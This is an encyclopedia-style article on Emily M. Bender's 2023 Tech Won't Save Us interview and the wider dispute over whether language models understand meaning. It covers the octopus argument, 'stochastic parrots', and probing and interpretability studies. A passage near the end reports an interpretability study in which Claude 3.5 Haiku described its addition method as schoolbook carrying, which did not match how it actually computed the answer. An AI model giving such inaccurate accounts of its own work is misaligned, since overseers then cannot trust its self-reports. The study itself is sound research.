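# Emily M. Bender's 2023 "Tech Won't Save Us" interview and the dispute over whether ChatGPT understands

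## The interview and its background

On 13 April 2023 the podcast Tech Won't Save Us released *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent w/ Emily M. Bender*, a 64-minute interview about the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had launched four and a half months earlier. Bender argues that ChatGPT produces fluent text but understands none of it, and that the people who read the text supply the meaning themselves. Many linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree, and the dispute has continued beyond the version of ChatGPT that started it. Bender returned to the show in May 2025 for *Generative AI Is Not Inevitable*, an episode that Marx (2025) presented as a discussion of the technology's harms. *Media*, Bender's running list of her articles and interviews, includes an Italian article she co-wrote in March 2026 on why ChatGPT seems intelligent without being so.

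Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics, the study and processing of language with computers. Outside that field, people know her mainly for two papers, one from 2020 about an octopus that imitates messages it does not understand and one from 2021 that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". The host, Paris Marx, uses the show to criticise the tech industry and persuade listeners to demand better technology. Bender was the only guest, so nobody represented OpenAI.

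### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program trained to predict which pieces of text are likely to occur together or come next. Language models are older than ChatGPT and have other uses. A speech recogniser can use one to decide that a speaker more probably said "recognise speech" than "wreck a nice beach". ChatGPT uses the same kind of prediction to write.

Training begins with an enormous collection of text and a network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary of words and parts of words is to come next. The training program then checks which item came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that item more probable. It repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody has to label the text for this stage, because the text itself shows which item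 comes next.

Take the words "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.25 |
| a | 0.05 |
| all other words together | 0.10 |

If the training text continues with "Canberra", the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that word's probability, here −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. An adjustment that raises the probability to 0.70 lowers the penalty to about 0.36. Training is made up of a vast number of these small reductions.

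The program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes a new table for the longer text. Suppose it picks "Canberra", which has a probability of 0.60, and a full stop then has a probability of 0.70. The probability of getting exactly "Canberra." is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. But about one time in four the program will pick "Sydney" and continue just as fluently. Developers can make it always pick the most likely word, but this helps only when that word is correct.

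Bender used this mechanism to explain a reporter's experience in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). Meghan McCarty Carino had asked a chatbot about that spring's bank failures and kept getting wrong dates. Bender replied that the program does not go to a database for relevant documents. It works out a likely next word, then the one after that, and with so much training data the result looks plausible whether or not it is true. (This fits a chatbot with no search tool, as ChatGPT ordinarily was at the time. Later versions can search the web, so that part of the explanation has aged.)

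A model trained only to predict text may well follow a question with three more, because many web pages contain lists of questions. To make a chatbot, OpenAI trained the model further. People wrote examples of good replies for it to imitate, then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that the second model would score its replies highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

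Bender's fullest short description of ChatGPT covers both stages of its training. In The New Republic's *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, a podcast from the same spring, she said that ChatGPT outputs sequences of words that people rate highly as answers and that are also plausible given the training data. Her Marketplace answer left out the ratings, which matter because, after the further training, a word's probability reflects what raters preferred as well as what people tend to write. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a 2026 paper, rejects Bender's view of meaning in its title but describes how chatbots work in nearly the same way, as a combination of patterns in text and the preferences of users. So the two sides can agree on roughly how ChatGPT works and still disagree about whether its output means anything.

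### From ChatGPT's release to the interview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days, according to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a long profile of Bender. The profile appeared in New York Magazine's issue of 27 February 2023 and went online on 1 March. It brought an argument from computational linguistics to general readers, and Marx's show notes link to it.

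Weil traced Bender's views to her training. As a student at Berkeley in 1993, Bender took introductory courses in programming and in morphology, the study of how words are built, and sat in a bar writing out on paper a program for a grammar of a Bantu language. She finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2000, worked for a start-up that built grammars for computers, joined the University of Washington in 2003 and launched its master's programme two years later. Throughout, she held that language is something people do together to reach a joint understanding, a view that gives little reason to be impressed by fluent text with no person behind it.

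Weil's profile plainly favors Bender, though it also includes the views of Christopher Manning, a Stanford computational linguist who thinks Bender defines meaning too narrowly. The two had debated at a conference in July 2022. Weil pointed out that Manning was a partner in a fund investing in AI and that Bender had no financial stake. Readers may want to know that, but it has no bearing on who is right about meaning.

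OpenAI then released GPT-4, a stronger model, in mid-March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Reporters in several countries called Bender, and her list for the weeks around the interview includes El País, La Repubblica, Die Zeit and BBC Radio 4. On 7 April she and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), spent an hour discussing GPT-4 and the letter in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Marx's interview came out six days later.

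### What Bender argued

The notes for the Tech Won't Save Us interview list three subjects: what it means to call ChatGPT a stochastic parrot, why Elon Musk was calling for a pause, and how the tech industry uses language to win people over to its story about technology. They also list reading but don't give Bender's arguments, so the reasoning below comes from her other interviews and statements of that period.

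In the 2021 paper, a stochastic parrot is a language model that joins word forms by probability without reference to meaning. By the time of the interview, other people had taken up the phrase. Four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that she kept encountering this comparison, and that people who make it want so badly for the models to be intelligent that they lower their view of human beings to match. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves open the serious question behind Altman's joke, whether human speech also rests partly on prediction.

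Bender denies that ChatGPT is intelligent. She told Marketplace that when people understand language, they imagine a mind behind it, even when the text comes from a machine that has none. In her account, the machine uses statistics about the distribution of words to produce more words. She would not say that ChatGPT lies, because lying means saying something other than what one believes, and in her view ChatGPT has no beliefs. She called its output "noninformation", a string of letters that becomes information or misinformation only when a person interprets it.

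Laura Marsh, one of the hosts at The New Republic, raised the objection that a newspaper is also just marks on a page until someone reads it. Bender agreed that the reader does the same work in both cases, but said the difference is where the text came from. A reporter talked to people, gathered information and chose words to communicate it, so a reader who infers a mind with something to convey is correct. The same inference about ChatGPT has no such basis. This is a better argument than the bare appeal to statistics because it identifies what ChatGPT's text lacks, a communicator with something to convey. It also depends on the claim, which her critics attack, that only a communicator with intentions can give text its meaning.

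OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In that New Republic conversation, Bender objected to this goal on engineering grounds, and she credited the argument to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the parrots paper. Serious engineering starts by settling what a system is for, what could go wrong and how to test it. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, and ChatGPT, Bender said, "isn't for anything in particular". She could imagine people using it to practise a foreign language, vary the dialogue of video game characters or brainstorm, though she thought all of these carried some risk. This objection is largely independent of the rest of her case, because it would stand even if ChatGPT understood every word.

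The pause letter annoyed Bender partly because it cited her. Its first footnote began with the parrots paper, to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 she protested that the paper was about large language models, not that kind of AI. She and her co-authors had already replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary accompanying DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* places responsibility on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*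 that the letter served the institute's supporters. Musk had signed it, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Bender called talk of AI catastrophe a sales technique, arguing that a product that might end the world must be extraordinary. This plausibly explains why a company might welcome such talk. It explains less about signers with nothing to sell, and it can't show that the danger is unreal.

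She began her criticism of the industry's vocabulary with "artificial intelligence". She preferred "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, a term from Stefano Quintarelli, a former member of Italy's parliament. The name makes it sound absurd to ask whether the software has feelings. It would do the same for almost any machine, so it weakens the influence of the usual term without settling what the machine can do. Her practical worry was accountability, because words that suggest a mind, she told The New Republic, make the software sound like something that could one day take the blame, when the blame belongs to the people who build it and decide to use it. She and Hanna cited GPT-4's own documentation, in which OpenAI used "hallucination" for false output but conceded in a footnote that the word might encourage people to think of the model as human.

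The harms she wanted people to discuss were already happening. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers soon after its release, because plausible text from a source that cannot vouch for it weakens a service that depends on trust. Elsewhere on the New Republic programme, the reporter Will Oremus described a worse case. ChatGPT had falsely named the law professor Jonathan Turley as a sexual harasser, giving details of a trip to Alaska and citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Days after Turley and the Post had publicised the error, Oremus found chatbots repeating the accusation and citing the articles that refuted it. Bender also pointed to bias in the training data and to exploitative labour behind the systems. Weil had reported that OpenAI's contract workers included people in Kenya who earned $2 an hour for reading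 and tagging the most disturbing material. Bender proposed disclosure of synthetic text and of how systems are trained, a right to human review of automated decisions, and legal responsibility for companies for the text their systems produce.

The reading linked from the Tech Won't Save Us notes reflects the same priorities. It includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures. The books include Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, and Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work*, a study of the hidden workers behind automated services. All the books on the list predate ChatGPT. They are good evidence that institutions had long been harming people with automated systems that nobody took for minds, but they contain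 very little about whether a chatbot understands what it writes.

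## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Bender's case that ChatGPT understands nothing rests on an argument that predates ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They were writing about BERT and GPT-2, two early models that other researchers already described as "understanding" text. The field remains divided. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

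### The argument

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. For example, "Open the window!" is an expression, and wanting the listener to open a particular window is an intent. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I between the set of expressions E and the set of intents I. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent that it can evoke, and understanding means recovering i from e.

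They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays constant wherever people use an expression. They represent conventional meaning as a relation, C ⊆ E × S, that pairs expressions with standing meanings. A listener needs both. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon", "Napoleon" conventionally names an emperor, and the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Standing meanings also depend on something outside language, because there has to be some way to interpret them, such as checking whether a sentence is true in a model of the world.

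The argument then takes four steps:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something that is not language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Nothing in the expressions fixes the other half of the pairs.
4. So the model cannot learn the relation, whether M or C.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so a critic has to reject one of them. To support the third, Bender and Koller borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because the definitions are also in Chinese. They also cite research finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and that toddlers learn a new word more readily when an adult is attending to the same object. These studies are good evidence about how children learn,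 but weaker evidence about what a machine could extract from text containing far more words than any child hears.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

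O manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He has noticed that these words turn up in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well accept it, but only because she gives the reply all its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot connect her words with bears or sticks, so he has nothing useful to send.

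Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear-attack scenario. It responded to a bare plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice. One of the five completions recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another offered "#YouCanDoIt". When they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

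That prediction failed quickly. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had also learned only by predicting text. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that when the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the paper's prompts, it got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points to later work in which researchers taught small networks to add integers. The bear advice is weaker evidence because, as Michael observed, GPT-3 had probably seen published guidance on wildlife, while the story calls for a solution to a new problem. Today's chatbots need no coaxing, but their training goes beyond predicting text, so GPT-3 remains the better test of what a model can learn from text prediction alone.

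How damaging this is depends on whether the claim at issue is the principle that a system trained only on form does not learn meaning, or the prediction that such a system will therefore fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Michael reads the octopus as an illustration of the principle. So did Bender in the conference's online discussion, where she said the point was to show what is missing from the octopus's input. In the same discussion, Koller maintained the prediction, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the octopus. The prediction is only that the system would fail some test, so no list of passed tests can refute it outright. But if failure is supposed to follow from the absence of meaning, a long run of successes should be some evidence against the prediction.

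The octopus thought experiment differs from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions perfectly by following rules. Searle argues that the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Bender and Koller made the riskier claim that the octopus's performance would break down. Anyone who now holds that a model's performance is irrelevant to whether it understands is using Searle's argument rather than theirs.

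Bender and Koller considered whether O, the octopus in their thought experiment, could keep up the conversation if it had seen enough text. They answered that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument works against a lookup table, but it is weaker against a system that finds a rule and applies it to new cases, as addition requires.

### What counts as meaning

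Christopher Manning, who debated Bender in 2022, rejects the definition in step 1. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world was a narrow, twentieth-century position, and he proposed that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. When asked how he defines meaning, he said he thought that was difficult. On his proposed view, meaning comes in degrees because a learner can know more or fewer of a word's contexts, and text supplies many of them. Bender replied in the debate that language takes at least two people attending to the same thing and working towards agreement on what one of them communicated. The octopus paper had already objected to using the slogan "meaning is use" to support a view like Manning's, on the grounds that "use" refers to what people do with words in the world, not to how words are distributed in text. This is a fair reading of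 the slogan, but it doesn't show that a word's distribution carries no meaning.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) offers a fuller alternative, conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Its best example is the postage stamp. People would still recognise stamps made of clear glass or bigger than a house, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Its links to payment, letters and delivery fix the concept, and text is full of those links. On this account, the octopus has parts of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what one looks like. Similarly, people who had never heard of H₂O had only part of the meaning of "water".

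Piantadosi and Hill also point to words such as "justice", which have no object to refer to. This counts against theories on which words stand for objects, but Bender and Koller's theory is not quite of that kind. They let intents concern bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so M can include "justice". The more damaging complaint is that Bender and Koller assume the link to something outside language without demonstrating it, though they do call theirs a working definition. They argue that relations among words leave out a core function of language, conveying intents, and that a network's internal representations are neither standing meanings nor intents. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model converts internal states into words and plans, in some implicit way, what a sentence will achieve, though in 2022 they could offer the planning only as probable.

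Philosophers have a different reason to doubt that speakers need contact with a thing to talk about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his one substantive belief about the man fits Gödel. It does so because Luke got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the pattern would lack that history and would not refer to anybody. This view, called externalism, goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. A model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's word, so the model's words may refer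 too, whether or not the model has any access to that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, and whether it needs at least an implicit intention to use words as that community does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how a model could refer without belonging to the community. On their account, a model's "Shakespeare" can refer derivatively, through a causal chain back to the original text.

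None of this directly contradicts the octopus paper. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words have a relation to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn that relation. Luke's case shows how much the two can differ. But externalism does challenge Bender's 2023 remark that a chatbot's output is "noninformation" until a person interprets it. If a sentence about Peano is already false when the chatbot prints it, then it has content before anyone reads it.

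### How much text gives away

Bender and Koller wrote that whatever the octopus learns reflects the islanders' intents, so they never claimed that a learner can get nothing from text. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much the octopus can learn from a reflection of those intents.

Michael illustrates the point with colour. In his example, O has worked out from messages alone where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms means. O then surfaces, and A shows him examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites. O can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it to him. Michael concludes that O learned what "lavender" means partly underwater and partly on land. Bender conceded something close to this in the conference discussion, saying that a learner with "a toe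 hold somewhere" could in principle combine it with the structure of language and get a long way. The remaining thesis is that text alone leaves out some necessary part of meaning, which might be small.

There is evidence that models can learn how the meanings of some words relate to one another with little or no data beyond text. Piantadosi and Hill cite one experiment in which a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space, and another in which a few grounded examples were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word representations from text models onto those of vision models accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concepts, and presents this as a challenge to the octopus argument.

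The octopus paper contains a thought experiment close to this. A model gets English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller thought the demand was ridiculous. The mapping results suggest that the text and the photographs share a lot of structure, so a few links might be enough to connect them, but they don't remove the need for links. When researchers fit the map using matched words and pictures, those matches provide the links.

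Guerzhoy thinks O might manage with even less. Astronomers began predicting the motions of the stars and planets with no idea what caused them, and a preference for simpler theories can help pick out the better one. O could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. Guerzhoy grants that O, unlike the astronomers, can't influence what he observes, which may affect how fast he learns. Guerzhoy also suggests that O might decode words about tides by comparing messages with the tides around him. That would already be grounding, which Guerzhoy acknowledges by calling it "cheating".

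In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) stated a version of the question mathematically. Their learner sees only strings, but it can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, much as a programmer's test might assert that 2+6 equals 8. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that lets a second procedure determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

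A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur, as in plain arithmetic. For such a language, the learner can always give two expressions the same label exactly when they are equal. To label an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first yes. The label is that string's position in the order, so "2+6" and "8" receive the same label.

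The method fails when values depend on context. Suppose the language contains a hidden number m and a function that returns whether n is less than m, and each program sets its own n. The learner has to find out where the function equals True. It asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 500 and gets a yes each time. Those answers fit both an infinite m, which makes the function true for every n, and m = 501, which makes it false from n = 501 onwards. However many yes answers the learner gets, some finite m will also fit them, so it can't tell whether the function is always true.

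Both sides can use these theorems. Text that contains assertions can reveal every equality in a simple language, so form may carry a strong signal about meaning. In other languages that signal is provably insufficient, and Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, though they don't prove it. The negative result supports grounding less than it seems to, because a learner that could run the programs would see the same finite series of trues and face the same choice between 501 and infinity. If n could never exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough to find it. The positive result is also limited, since knowing that "2+6" and "8" match does not connect either of them to eight coconuts.

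### Programs as a test case

Bender and Koller also used an example from Java, a programming language, where meaning is easier to define. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program and report the result. They agreed that this test is unfair, because the training data lack any information about what a machine should do with the code.

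Real code on GitHub does contain such information in its unit tests, short checks that state what a function should return for a given input. When colleagues pointed this out, Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Two weeks after the podcast, Bender kept this restriction in the slides for her University of Washington class *Neural language models*, specifying "no understanding of what unit tests mean".

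Michael doubts that a learner needs special equipment. A Java test often consists of the command assertEquals, a function call and the expected result. A model that has to predict what comes after the function call is in effect being asked to work out the function's value.

Jin and Rinard (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a network with 350 million adjustable numbers on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text showed five starting grids and their final grids as symbols, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned each starting grid into its final one. They trained the network only to predict the next symbol. Given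 10,000 new sets of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

Jin and Rinard then looked for signs that the network represented the robot's state. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, using the network's internal activity after each command. The network's training text never showed these intermediate states. The most powerful probe scored 82.3 per cent and the simplest 63.2 per cent.

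A probe might score well even if the network stored only a list of commands, because the probe itself could have learned Karel's rules. To test this, the researchers changed what the commands meant, for example by making "turn right" move the robot forward, and trained new probes on the same internal activity. If the network stored only the commands, the new probes should have scored as well as the originals. Instead, the scores fell to 76.1 and 53.1 per cent. The drop is small for the powerful probe, which can presumably work out more of the commands' meaning itself, but the result supports the view that the network represented what the original commands do.

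Nobody had equipped this network to interpret its examples, so the result counts against the condition Bender and Koller attached to unit tests. It doesn't bear on their original Java case, because the Karel texts included inputs and outputs. The task also ran in the opposite direction, from results to a program, and used a tiny language without loops or conditions. Still, the Java case describes GitHub poorly, because GitHub contains some evidence of what its code does.

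### Whether ChatGPT learned only from form

In the octopus paper, Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. ChatGPT has never fit that definition, because OpenAI also trained it on people's rankings of its replies. Bender and Koller also discussed systems outside their definition, writing that a model trained on text plus grounding data can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. Their examples of such data included photographs and dialogues with notes on whether the communication succeeded, and they called this approach an exciting avenue of research.

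Human ratings resemble those annotated dialogues. When a rater reads a request and prefers the reply that does what the person wanted, that preference is evidence of what the request was for. The evidence is weak, since a ranking comes without reasons and a rater may prefer a reply that merely sounds right, but it is evidence about intent that the original text does not contain.

ChatGPT's users could send it only text when the interview came out, but image input arrived later in 2023. A captioned photograph pairs words with something other than language, a pairing that the example of the jumping dogs left out. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) argues that networks can be grounded in this way because they represent both words and pictures as lists of numbers. A model can learn from captions what "dog" applies to, but rarely why somebody would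 mention a dog, so pictures probably help more with conventional meaning than with communicative intent. Running code supplies what the Java story left out more directly, because a model whose developers execute its programs during training and reward correct results is learning from what the code does.

In a talk revisiting the octopus paper, Bender (2025) still described language models, with GPT-3 as the example, as systems whose only input is form. This is accurate for GPT-3, but the chatbots people now use also learn from ratings, pictures and program results. Her conclusion applies to them only with another premise, perhaps that these inputs carry too little of what speakers intend. That premise may be true, but the octopus thought experiment can't establish it because the octopus had none of these inputs.

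## What "stochastic parrot" says about how the models work

The octopus argument was about what a system can learn from text. A year later Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, turned to the text such a system produces. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". People usually argue about the passage as if it made one claim. It makes at least five, and evidence against one can leave the others standing:

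- No communicative intent lies behind the text.
- The text does not rest on any model of the world.
- It does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind.
- The program joins word forms according to how probably they go together.
- Whatever meaning the text has, the reader supplies.

Hardly anyone disputes that the program uses probability in the last step, when it picks a word from a table like the one for "The capital of Australia is". People disagree about what the program does to produce that table.

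Most of the paper is about the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models, the biases in text gathered from the internet, and datasets too large for their makers to document. Google dismissed two of its authors, Gebru and Mitchell, though the company called Gebru's departure a resignation. The earliest stories in *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's list of press coverage, are about these departures.

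### ELIZA and the reader's part

The claim about readers has the longest history. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, often called the first chatbot. The notes for Marx's interview cite it. Bender (2026) explains in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that some of ELIZA's rules swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Other rules responded to keywords. If the user typed "everybody", the program could return "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

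Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going by turning statements into questions. The writer Ben Tarnoff points out in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *AI Criticism Has a Decades-Long History* that this saved Weizenbaum from encoding any knowledge of the outside world. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychotherapists thought it promised automated therapy, and some experts took it for real progress in understanding language. Tarnoff says the experts' reaction bothered Weizenbaum most. The tendency to credit a fluent program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

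Bender explains the effect through research on how people interpret language. In her account, readers work out what an author must have meant by choosing these words, given what the author knows and who the audience is. They don't just unpack meaning that the author put into the words, as many people imagine. A note on the fridge that says "The shop shuts at six" may mean "please go before then", which nobody could tell from the words alone. So readers have to imagine an author, and they do it by reflex, even when a machine produced the text. A chat format with turn-taking and the use of "I" strengthens the illusion.

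ELIZA is good evidence that feeling understood by a program proves nothing about the program, but much weaker evidence that later programs understand as little as it did. ELIZA could keep a conversation going without adding information, whereas ChatGPT answers questions, and even someone who feels no connection with it can check whether the answers are right.

### A description or a testable claim?

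Bender discussed the phrase in October 2024 with the editors of an education journal, who published the conversation as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She would rather people think of the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, than of the bird, which she assumes has an inner life. "Stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, so the output is not usually a verbatim copy of the training text. The phrase applies to models that people use to generate text. In late 2020 most language models still worked inside other systems, such as speech recognisers, where the speaker supplied the content. Bender and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" in warning about text generation, which later became the main use.

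Bender told the editors that calling a language model a stochastic parrot is "just a description", and that it becomes an insult only when applied to people. But a description can be wrong. If the phrase meant only that developers trained a program to predict strings and that it picks words by probability, it would fit GPT-3 whatever GPT-3 wrote. Bender also means that the program has no inner life, and she said that when its output is true or useful, "that's by chance". Taken literally, the remark about chance is false. A program that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 does so because most people who write about Australia know its capital. Perhaps she means only that nothing in the program aims at truth, which is easier to defend but harder to test.

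Altman's "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" is an objection only to the thin version of the description. One of the editors, Robert Farrow, repeated a similar joke by a philosopher, who had said that he too thought one word after the next. Bender replied that people who know a language always experience its form together with guesses about what the speaker meant, while a language model has only the form. She had earlier complained that the comparison belittles people, and she now added that Altman made it because it let him make bigger claims for his product. In the 2025 talk already mentioned, Bender used the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" to introduce the topic of dehumanisation.

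Bender is right that the tweet establishes very little, since people could predict words and do other things too. But the tweet does expose a gap in the argument that a program understands nothing because it predicts words. If a person can both predict and understand, prediction alone doesn't show a lack of understanding. The argument has to rest on something the program lacks, such as a model of the world, which researchers can look for inside a network.

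### Looking for a model of the world

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the same general design as GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position. The training games were made up of random legal moves, each recorded as a symbol standing for a square. The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

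The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move, then tested it on those games. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes, as Jin and Rinard later did with Karel programs, to identify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The network's next predictions fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 when the activity was left alone. This worked even for positions that legal play could never produce.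 So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

The successful probe was itself a small network, so it might have computed part of the board position itself. A simpler, linear probe had misclassified about a fifth of the squares. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe is very accurate if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, because the network being probed had recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

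Other networks predict well even though their internal models of the world are much less accurate. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' routes were nearly always valid, but the street map they implied contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to 67 per cent. In their Othello tests, a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly, so the training data matter a great deal. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to calculate forces, the law it had learned was not Newton's. Guerzhoy had hoped that a learner like the octopus might find the simplest world that could have produced its data, but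 this network did not.

All of these networks are small and specialised, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified stand-in for the network, made of parts that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those parts influenced one another. They then tested their findings by changing the activity inside the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

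They also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before writing the second line, the model had activated "rabbit" as a possible ending. When they suppressed that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is hard to reconcile with the word "haphazardly". It also supports Piantadosi and Hill, who in 2022 could only suggest that models plan what they write.

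Another of the Anthropic results fits Bender's view better. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a precise calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it produced the schoolbook explanation of carrying the one, which reflected how people write about addition rather than how it had found the answer. The researchers' method for studying the model gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

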